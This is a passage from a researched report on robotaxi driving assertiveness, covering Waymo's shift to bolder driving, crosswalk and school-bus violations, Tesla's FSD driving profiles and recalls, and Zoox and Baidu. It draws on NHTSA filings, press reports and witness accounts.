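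Earlier tests were smaller or less thorough. Scarì and colleagues report that Sadigh's original study had eight participants, who saw the road from above, and that its systematic results covered little more than whether participants yielded. Another team tested its own controller at intersections with 24 people and asked them about safety and comfort, but each person encountered it only three times. In Chandra and colleagues' study, 26 of 27 participants could pick out the more aggressive of two simulated drivers. They judged paths that the planner had generated, so the result shows that people can recognise its driving styles but is little evidence of how it feels to encounter them in traffic.

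None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how people behave once they are used to the robotaxis on their street. Drivers may learn that a robotaxi always backs off if they don't slow down. In our example, the robotaxi would then stop nudging once fewer than a third of drivers yielded, which would give drivers even less reason to make room. Scarì and colleagues cite several field and simulator experiments in which people followed automated vehicles more closely or accepted shorter gaps around them, often because they trusted the vehicles to be predictable. This is some evidence that people adapt to automated vehicles, but it doesn't prove that they exploit them.

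Planners usually ignore the possibility that human drivers will adapt to a robotaxi's behavior and exploit it. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found in simulation that probing a driver worked better than passive learning, but it assumes that the human doesn't adapt and leaves that problem to future work. A robotaxi could counter exploitation by sometimes refusing to yield, though it would have to accept more risk in some encounters to get better treatment in later ones.

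### What companies disclose

It isn't publicly known how closely any robotaxi follows these methods. Waymo's approach, outlined in the first section, resembles learned joint prediction combined with reinforcement learning. The company's descriptions don't include a courtesy weight or a social-preference angle. Such a preference may exist only implicitly, in the training examples and rewards. Outsiders can't tell from watching a Waymo car nudge into a lane how much weight its software gives to the delay for the driver behind.

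Some of this research has links to the car industry. Toyota Research Institute helped fund both Schwarting's and Chandra's studies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filed a provisional patent disclosure that names Schwarting and his four co-authors as inventors. According to Scarì and colleagues, studies of how people behave in traffic influenced Nissan's design of automated vehicles. None of this shows that a robotaxi now carrying passengers uses one of the published planners.

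## What changed in Waymo's driving in 2024 and 2025?

Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive, as one of its managers confirmed to the Wall Street Journal in late 2025. By then, riders and other road users had noticed the cars taking their turn more readily at four-way stops, driving round parked vehicles and setting off sooner behind pedestrians. Waymo has not said which parts of the software it changed or when, so most of the evidence comes from press tests and eyewitness accounts.

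### Waymo's stated strategy

Waymo explained the change in its cars' driving in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, published in the Journal on 2 December 2025 (Bindley, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to scale up in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive.

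Always giving way becomes a bigger problem as the fleet grows. One car that lets everybody else go first delays other drivers by a few seconds at a junction. When hundreds of cars do it, the same drivers lose those seconds several times a day. The cars also meet each other, and when two that always give way reach a junction at the same time, neither goes first.

Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking. He said Waymo designs its software to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules can conflict, as when a car must either stay behind a stopped delivery truck or cross a double yellow line. Bindley said in a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that Waymo had no intention of making its cars bend rules. That may well be true, but software that engineers reward for making progress can break a rule they wanted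 it to keep.

The effort began before 2024. In The Journal's podcast episode *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), Bindley said Ludwick had described it as going on "for a while now", through regular software updates. In January 2022, Waymo wrote that its cars behaved more confidently after updates introduced gradually during 2021 (Waymo, 2022). It rejected fixed rules such as always staying 40 cm from any other object, because a car in a dense city sometimes has to fit between a double-parked truck and an oncoming car. A car that adapts its clearance will sometimes pass closer to things than a fixed rule would allow, which may seem bold to passengers.

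### A crosswalk test in December 2024

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested whether Waymo's cars would stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He took one step off the kerb and stood still. In more than 20 attempts, the cars stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to yield in one week. The road has a 35 mph speed limit, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. Fowler could not work out why some cars stopped. Crossing with a second person or in lighter traffic only sometimes made a difference.

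Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. Fowler was standing still, so the software may have estimated that the chance of him continuing to cross was below its threshold for stopping. Fowler objected that California law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever they predict the person will do.

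Philip Koopman agreed with Fowler and argued that robotaxis could stop conspicuously, which might encourage other drivers to stop too. But Waymo's point about neighbouring cars has some merit, because a pedestrian who walks past a stopped car may step in front of one still moving in the next lane. Waymo admitted that its cars' behaviour around pedestrians could improve.

Fowler's test was small. If he made exactly 20 attempts and six cars stopped, the 95% interval for the true share of cars that would stop runs from about 12% to 54%, and he varied the conditions as he went. The test also has no baseline, since nobody had run it at that crosswalk a year earlier. Complaints about Waymo cars at crosswalks go back at least to June 2024, when NBC News interviewed 30 school crossing guards in San Francisco and one in four described a close call with one, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed a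 Woman in a Driverless Waymo*. Fowler's result is good evidence that the cars often failed to yield at one crosswalk in late 2024, but it doesn't show whether they had recently started driving more assertively.

### Creeping forward in May 2025

Before the Journal's report, the clearest account of a change in Waymo's driving style came from three rides that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took with a San Francisco Chronicle reporter in May 2025. In SFist's retelling, *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), their car began to roll at a crosswalk before the pedestrian had reached the other side. Riggs, who had studied Waymo's cars for years, said he was seeing much more anticipation and assertiveness.

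Starting this early saves little time at a single crossing. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.3 metres per second and still has six metres to go after passing the front of the car. A car that waits until the person reaches the kerb waits another 4.6 seconds, while one that moves off when they are two metres clear waits about 1.5 seconds. But where people keep stepping into the road, saving those three seconds can let the car get through before the next person arrives.

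David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, explained the company's reasoning to the Chronicle. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, the people who drive the cars to train them had to obey every traffic law and also get passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time. Waymo had expected a trade-off, but Margines said it didn't find one, because other people on the road can better predict what an assertive driver will do. SFist reported his claim that the new behaviour had also made the cars safer, but said it hadn't seen the supporting data.

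The Chronicle's *Waymos are getting more assertive* describes a video that Margines offered as an example. A Waymo is crossing a junction in Austin on a rainy night when a sedan comes out from behind a truck into its path. The Waymo brakes hard, swerves left, straightens and taps its horn. It had the right of way and reacted quickly, but a very cautious car would have braked too, so only the horn suggests a change in driving style.

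Ludwick later told the Journal that the cars' common-sense decisions do involve trade-offs. He and Margines may have been talking about different things, since a car can give up a little clearance to make progress in a single decision even if the fleet as a whole doesn't crash more often.

### How strong is the evidence for each behaviour?

The table grades the behaviours that the newspapers reported in 2025.

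| Behaviour | Who described it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn beside a no-U-turn sign | Two police officers who saw it | Strong |
| Moving off before a pedestrian has finished crossing | Riggs and a reporter in the car; separately, a pedestrian | Fairly strong |
| Going first in a tie at a four-way stop | Bindley, who was in another car at the junction | Moderate |
| Changing lanes in a tunnel | One driver behind the two cars | Moderate |
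| Changing lanes without signalling | Bindley, in her own report | Moderate |
| Rolling through a stop | A resident, repeating what a friend had told her | Weak |
| Accelerating hard as the light turns green | The subheading of the Journal's article, with no example | Very weak |

The U-turn happened in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, just after midnight on Saturday 27 September 2025. Levenson and Rosenhall reported in the New York Times that two officers looking for drunk drivers saw the car turn from a left-turn-only lane, right next to the sign. It stopped when they followed it with their lights flashing, and they spoke to a Waymo representative through the car's intercom. According to Newsday (2025), the police called the turn a "glitch" and could not write a ticket, because in California only a human driver or operator could be ticketed for a moving violation. A state law allowing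 officers to issue notices to driverless cars was due to take effect in July 2026.

This is the best-documented incident, but its connection with assertiveness is doubtful. No account describes the car taking a gap or the right of way from another road user. Its software may have failed to recognise the sign, its map may have lacked the restriction, or the software may have accepted a violation to save time. Only in the last case would the turn result from giving more weight to progress. Waymo said it took "immediate steps to address this" but did not give a cause.

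The lane changes are harder to judge. Sophia Yen, a startup founder, was driving behind two Waymo cars in a two-lane tunnel in September when both changed lanes at the same time. She compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver and said on the podcast that they were going very fast. Her account is first-hand, but Bindley doesn't report a measured speed or say whether the manoeuvre broke a rule. The car that failed to use its turn signal had, seconds earlier, set off alongside the car next to it at a multilane four-way stop in Pacific Heights, apparently to avoid waiting its turn. A car that doesn't signal is harder to predict, whereas Margines said assertive driving makes cars easier to predict.

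Cossette Drossler, who lives in the same neighbourhood, passed on a friend's story of a Waymo car that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. That doesn't disprove the story, since a car can fail to do what its engineers intended, but the story is second-hand.

Some later accounts went further than the evidence. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins lists running red lights among the behaviours that the Journal had observed, but Bindley's Journal article doesn't mention it. He also treats the death of KitKat, a well-known San Francisco cat, as a drawback of the cars' new confidence. Bindley mentions the cat among examples of bolder driving and puts its death in November, while Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*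 (2026) gives October. According to the Los Angeles Times, the cat had wandered under the car. No published evidence connects its death with the change in driving style, and setting off without detecting an animal under the car is a different problem from driving too assertively.

### What riders and residents made of it

Jennifer Jeffries is the most useful witness to the change because she rode often both before and after it. She had spent nearly 50 hours in Waymo cars since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, and one once left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. By late 2025 she was happy to take them downtown and thought they drove at least as well as an Uber driver. She also told Bindley that they sometimes went closer to other cars than a human driver would.

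Marc Schreiber, by contrast, said he had liked the cars better when they followed traffic law strictly. As he was walking through a crosswalk, a Waymo had begun to accelerate as soon as he passed its front. Drossler didn't want to sit behind a car making a full stop on an empty street, and she admitted to rolling through stops herself when she thought it was safe, but she didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it was.

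Readers who discussed *Waymos are getting more assertive* on the forum Tildes were mostly pleased. One, who drove on San Francisco's west side every day, called the cars assertive rather than aggressive. Another had ridden in a car that tried to cross three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. It signalled, but soon stopped trying and went round the block, which suggests that the cars still yielded when nobody made room. People who comment on such articles are not a representative sample, and several of them preferred the cars to human drivers.

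Complaints continued in 2026. A Los Angeles Times columnist described her robotaxi nudging into rush-hour traffic in Venice Beach to turn left, which she called a "jerk move". Gazetteer SF's *Waymo’s double parking problem is our double parking problem* mentions residents' suspicions that the cars had become more aggressive, including at right turns, where they nudged past pedestrians. Uber and Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo for passengers, protested outside the CPUC's offices in January, objecting that the cars had blocked traffic and killed pets. More assertive driving would address only the blocked traffic.

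The cars also remained very cautious around people on foot in some situations, and a person standing close to one could still keep it from moving. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man punching the windows of a Waymo car in San Francisco in January 2026 and shouting at its three passengers. The car stayed put for about six minutes and drove off only when he had moved far enough away. One of the passengers, Doug Fulop, stopped using Waymo at night afterwards.

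### Why outsiders can't measure the change

These accounts agree on the direction of the change, and Waymo confirms it, but they don't show how large it was. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, so more people were riding in the cars and driving beside them. If a fleet covers twice as many miles, residents will see about twice as many odd manoeuvres even if its driving stays the same. Expectations also affect what people notice. Bindley began asking around after a Waymo had surprised her at a four-way stop, and the San Bruno officers had just been talking about how human the cars were becoming when they saw the U-turn.

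Witnesses also can't tell whether a car accepts more risk or predicts better. A car that moves off early behind a pedestrian may require less clearance, or it may predict more accurately that the person will keep walking.

Waymo published its description of its software, outlined in the first section, on 9 December 2025, a week after the Journal's article. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents the description as an attempt to win trust after the deaths of pets. Neither Ludwick nor Margines told the newspapers which parts of the software Waymo had adjusted, by how much or in which release.

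Changes made through a formal recall are documented much more precisely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which concerns a defect in how the cars behaved around school buses, records that Waymo updated the software in every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo does not have to file such a report when it makes its cars more assertive in taking their turn, unless that assertiveness turns out to be a defect. Outsiders cannot tell when that change began or how large it was without release notes or a test that runs the same traffic scenes through older and newer versions of the software.

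## How have Tesla, Zoox and Baidu set the balance?

Tesla lets car owners choose how assertively its driver-assistance software drives. Zoox and Baidu, like Waymo, set the driving style of their robotaxis themselves. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service where, unlike in an owner's car, nobody on board has the job of correcting the software.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla sells its driver-assistance software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Engineers class this as Level 2, or partial, automation, so a Tesla owner using FSD is not riding in a robotaxi.

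Tesla lets the driver choose a driving profile. Early versions of the software, called FSD Beta, offered Chill, Average and Assertive, and by late 2025 the choices ranged from Sloth to Mad Max. A bolder profile changes several behaviors at once, such as how closely the car follows the one ahead and how often it changes lanes.

An owner in a hurry may want the software to give delay more weight. In the first section's example, the car stops if the chance of a conflict is above about 0.001. If the owner could make a needless stop count ten times as much, that threshold would rise to about 0.01. The car would then accept nearly ten times the risk before stopping, and a pedestrian in its path would have no say. A real driving profile may change only speed and spacing, but those also affect people outside the car.

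One feature in the profile settings let the car roll through stop signs. Tesla introduced it in October 2020, and according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it met seven conditions:

- the driver had enabled the feature in the profile settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
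- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had a good enough view as it approached;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise, it came to a complete stop. So Tesla's engineers had limited the feature to slow, apparently empty junctions. At 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second), a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in about a metre, plus the distance it travels before it starts braking.

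The benefit was also small. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², rolling through at that speed instead of stopping saves about 1.3 seconds, plus any time it would have stood still. A full stop gives the sensors that extra time to detect a cyclist they have missed, which matters because three of the seven conditions depend on what the car can detect.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable its rolling-stop feature through a recall. The recall covered all 53,822 vehicles with the relevant software, whether or not their drivers had enabled the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to rolling stops. NHTSA could therefore get a company to withdraw an assertive setting that broke traffic law before anyone had linked it to a crash.

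A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta under pressure from NHTSA (Fortune, 2023). The agency's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections included failing to stop completely and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. The first recall had disabled a feature that Tesla designed to roll through stop signs, but this did not ensure that the software would always stop.

Tesla added the Mad Max driving profile in 2025. *Tesla vuelve a las andadas y añade el modo Mad Max*, a short user-posted summary on the Spanish link-sharing site Menéame, describes the profile as exceeding speed limits and changing lanes more often. The post is weak evidence of how the profile drives, and it gives no speeds or crash rates.

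European drivers could previously let Tesla's software exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Auto.cz's *Co nového v Tesle* reports that Tesla is reducing this to 10% and resetting it to zero after each drive. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system, confirmed the restriction. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the highest setting falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would need 27 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 15 metres from 55 km/h, excluding reaction time.

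### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

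Six crash reports each describe a car entering a junction against a red light and colliding with other vehicles. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely before setting off. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A repeated fault at one junction suggests the software may have misread the signals. If so, a more cautious profile might not have helped, because the software would still have classified the light as green.

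NHTSA is looking especially at whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver enough time to intervene. Suppose a stopped car wrongly sets off at a red light, accelerating at 2 m/s². A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop it within three metres, probably before it reaches crossing traffic. But a car that drifts sideways from the middle of its lane at 1 m/s may cross the centre line in less than a second, before a driver with the same reaction time starts to correct it.

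NHTSA had received 62 complaints from the public by 3 December, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Ott compares this number with the 58 incidents in October, but those included 44 complaints along with crash and media reports. Complaints therefore rose by 18, or about 41%, in two months. Publicity about the investigation may have encouraged more people to complain, and neither count is adjusted for miles driven.

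The agency asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD, a timeline of each crash and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked for the software version in each incident, but not specifically for the driving profile. Without knowing the profile, it would be hard to tell whether violations are more common in the bolder ones.

NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to respond from 19 January to 23 February 2026. In March, it upgraded a separate investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA*. That investigation concerns how FSD handles glare and other poor visibility, not traffic violations.

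### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys and a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla also began commercial service there with the Cybercab, a two-seat car that normally has no steering wheel, mirrors or pedals, so a passenger can't press a brake pedal if the car starts to run a red light.

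NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab the same day, but it concerns the vehicle's design. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency is examining how Tesla decided that the car met federal safety standards, including whether Tesla treated some as inapplicable. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and one standard requires brakes the driver operates by foot.

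Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies with federal safety standards. Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions by the 30 October deadline and asked the agency to keep its answers confidential. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that a 30-page guide for emergency responders is public, but that it doesn't explain how the car meets the standards. NHTSA has not said that the car violates any of the standards.

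A separate petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents, none involving a crash or injury, and three links to video footage that the petitioner supplied. According to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026), NHTSA opened a review of the petition on 9 October and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

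Even if the allegation is correct, the cause could be either a failure to recognise that the lower limit is in force or a decision to exceed it, and only the second would reflect assertiveness. The number of incidents can't give a reliable rate either. NHTSA estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles, but Lambert suspects that many of these aren't carrying passengers, since volunteers tracking the service counted only a few dozen active cars in June.

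### Zoox's lane-crossing recall

Zoox recalled the software in 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near intersections or block crosswalks. The company had found 62 cases of unnecessary line crossing between 26 August and 5 December, about four a week. It knew of no collisions linked to the problem.

Zoox's cars made some of these manoeuvres to avoid blocking traffic. CarScoops lists three causes from Zoox's filing: the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the route changed unexpectedly, and the cars made "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". In a TechCrunch report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Zoox said such manoeuvres were common among human drivers but didn't meet its own standards. It gave the example of a robotaxi stopping in a crosswalk at a red light to avoid blocking the intersection.

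This can happen when a robotaxi enters a junction and the traffic ahead stops before the car can clear the other side. If it stays there, it blocks the cross street. Moving forward may put it in the crosswalk, and going round the queue may take it over the centre line. A heavier penalty for blocking cross traffic makes the planner more likely to choose one of those two moves. The car could avoid the choice by waiting at the stop line until there was room beyond the junction, although drivers behind might think it was hesitating at a green light.

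Misjudging whether a stopped vehicle is double-parked can make a robotaxi too assertive or too cautious. If the software mistakes a car waiting at a light for a parked one, it may try to drive round it. If it mistakes a double-parked van for a car in a queue, it may wait behind it for a long time. Setting the planner to overtake more readily would shorten that wait but make the first mistake more dangerous. Better recognition of parked vehicles would help with both problems.

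Zoox did not say how many of the 62 cases came from each cause, so the share due to avoiding obstruction is unknown. Its filing with NHTSA shows that a software update on 7 November fixed only some of the problems. The company developed another update in December and installed it on all affected cars on public roads by 19 December.

Two other Zoox recalls concern cars that moved when they should have waited. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare fault in which a stopped car could lose track of a person lying beside it and set off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026 that was hidden by heavy smoke and that firefighters had not yet marked with cones. The car braked hard and tried to steer away, then reversed with guidance from remote staff. Both recalls involve a failure to recognise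 danger rather than a deliberate choice to accept more risk to save time.

### Baidu in Wuhan

Baidu faced the opposite complaint in Wuhan. In July 2024, Chinese and foreign news organisations reported complaints from residents that its Apollo Go robotaxis drove slowly, hesitated at junctions and held up rush-hour traffic. The service's Chinese name means roughly "radish runs fast", and local people changed it to "silly radish".

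The complaints came while the city's taxi drivers were objecting to competition from the cheap driverless rides, and that dispute may have drawn more attention to the cars' faults. The complaints show that people found the cars frustrating, but not how often the cars delayed traffic or whether they did so more than human taxi drivers. They also don't distinguish hesitation by the planner from stops caused by a malfunction or a wait for remote help. Because they date from 2024, they are a poor guide to how assertively Apollo Go's cars drive in 2026.

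### Who chooses, and who bears the risk?

With FSD, Tesla decides which profiles to offer and the owner chooses among them. The owner saves time by using a bolder profile and is legally responsible for supervising the car. But a cyclist or another driver may be hurt if the owner fails to correct the car in time. A careful owner can reduce the risk only for people near that car, while Tesla can reduce it for everyone by removing an option, as it did with rolling stops.

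A robotaxi's operator chooses how it drives, but passengers and people outside the car share the physical risk. The operator has a commercial reason to avoid both crashes and slow journeys, but less reason to avoid delaying other drivers. Its choice also affects the whole fleet. Hundreds of Zoox cars could make the same faulty manoeuvres, but the company could find them in its own records and update every car.

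## When did efforts to avoid one hazard lead to illegal driving?

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses because their software gave too much weight to keeping out of the buses' way. A similar mistake may have sent seven cars into closed freeway lanes in May 2026. In other cases, the software missed a sign or lost sight of a police officer, or a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

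### Why did the cars drive past school buses?

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off.

Waymo's software also has features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo has good reason to build such features, because its cars have delayed transit vehicles and fire engines. In recall report 25E084, submitted to NHTSA on 10 December 2025, Waymo explains how these features led to illegal driving. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to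 clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. It began with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed that release widely in mid-September. The filing doesn't describe what the new method got wrong about buses. The software might, for example, have predicted that a bus was about to pull away while children were still getting off.

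A made-up example shows how a change in prediction can have this effect. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 points for blocking a priority vehicle and 4 for passing a stop arm. If it estimates a 5% chance that the car is blocking the bus, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.5, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises that estimate to 60%, the expected penalty for waiting is 6, so the car passes the stop arm. The penalties haven't changed, and the new method could even be more accurate than the old one in most traffic. Engineers who tested the predictions and the penalties separately might miss the problem.

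Waymo's remedy was a software update that no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In the example, this is like raising the penalty for passing a stop arm above 10, so the car waits even if the software is certain it is blocking the bus. The filing doesn't specify whether Waymo also corrected the predictions.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman disputes that the cars were clearing the way. He writes that those that stopped and set off again were generally not repositioning to avoid blocking the bus, and that at least one stopped only when it was almost past. He adds that a car has no reason to move, because the bus won't leave until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals. His first point is compatible with Waymo's account, in which the software judged, perhaps wrongly, that the cars were in the way.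 His point about the bus not leaving holds even for a car that really is blocking it, and Waymo in effect accepts this in its remedy. But Waymo's explanation in the recall doesn't cover a car that stops too late.

### Which violations did the defect cause?

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but drove on before the bus's arm had retracted. The company found the case through its own monitoring. On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how that car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it.

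That same month, Waymo's engineers identified the defect while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On 30 October an internal committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the fix by 17 November, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the defect, all issued for events between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

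School districts had counted about twice as many violations. Austin's school district had recorded 19 by 20 November, according to its letter to Waymo that day, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Atlanta's schools had reported six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). These totals aren't quite comparable with Waymo's, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as one did on 22 September.

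The dates show that the defect can't account for every case. Atlanta's count starts in May. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's starts in the first week of classes in August. That is about a month before Waymo's first known case. Waymo's engineers were investigating an increase, so cars must have illegally passed buses before. The filing gives no cause for those earlier violations.

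Five of the 19 incidents in Austin happened after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the fix during part of this period, so some of the five cars may not have had it yet.

The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. Waymo declined to stop. The school district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to Futurism's *Straight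 Bussin*. By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

The best-documented violation after the fix happened in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), students were boarding a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

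Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus during the stop crashed.

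The software had acted cautiously by stopping when other drivers didn't and asking the agent before moving. The NTSB hasn't said why the agent gave the wrong answer. One guess is that the four cars that had already gone past made the bus look inactive.

The ADS can reject remote advice, but in this case the car proceeded on it. The wrong "no" sent the car past a bus where children were boarding, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have delayed it briefly, so the system could reasonably require more evidence before accepting a "no". Suppose that agents wrongly clear one active bus in 200 and that cars send queries about 1,000 active buses a week. Five cars a week would then pass illegally. If a second agent had to agree, that would fall to about one every 40 weeks. This assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both look at the same camera images. It would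 also double the number of answers staff have to give, and a backlog of confirmation requests stranded cars during San Francisco's power cut.

Six weeks earlier, in a December request, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which staff or software may decide that a car can proceed.

### Has the remedy worked?

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, and officials said people were driving in the vast majority of them, according to School Bus Fleet. These totals don't show who does better, because Austin has far more human drivers than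 Waymo cars. A comparison needs the number of times each group meets a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each of its vehicles.

The school district also tried to help by providing a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, according to a trade-press article filed with the Oregon Legislature as testimony. A district official said his staff had done whatever Waymo asked, but that "another two or three violations" followed. Such a test can show whether the cars recognise different buses and their signals. It is less likely to expose a bad prediction in moving traffic, and it couldn't have prevented the agent's mistake in January.

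By mid-January, Austin's count of illegal school bus passes had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That is five more in about eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, compared with an average of 1.5 a week before 20 November. The rate had probably fallen, although the school holidays account for some of the difference.

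On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

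Both statements can be true if cars kept passing buses over the winter and then largely stopped. Neither is a good measure of how well the fix worked. NHTSA is comparing several months before the fix with almost a year after it, so a majority of incidents could come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell. Waymo's claim covers only citations, and few school buses run in summer. The two districts had counted 25 cases by 20 November 2025, at least 20 of them from before the fix was complete. If NHTSA's total includes those cases, more than 20 incidents must have come after the fix to make up a majority.

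The remedy may also have worked as Waymo described without addressing the causes of most of these incidents, because it removed only one reason for driving past a bus. It did nothing about a remote agent's error, and perhaps little about whatever had caused the violations in May and August 2025. NHTSA says the query will look for the causes of the incidents that occurred after the remedy.

### Between the cones

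NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a second set of violations, which happened on freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo reported in its filing that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures.

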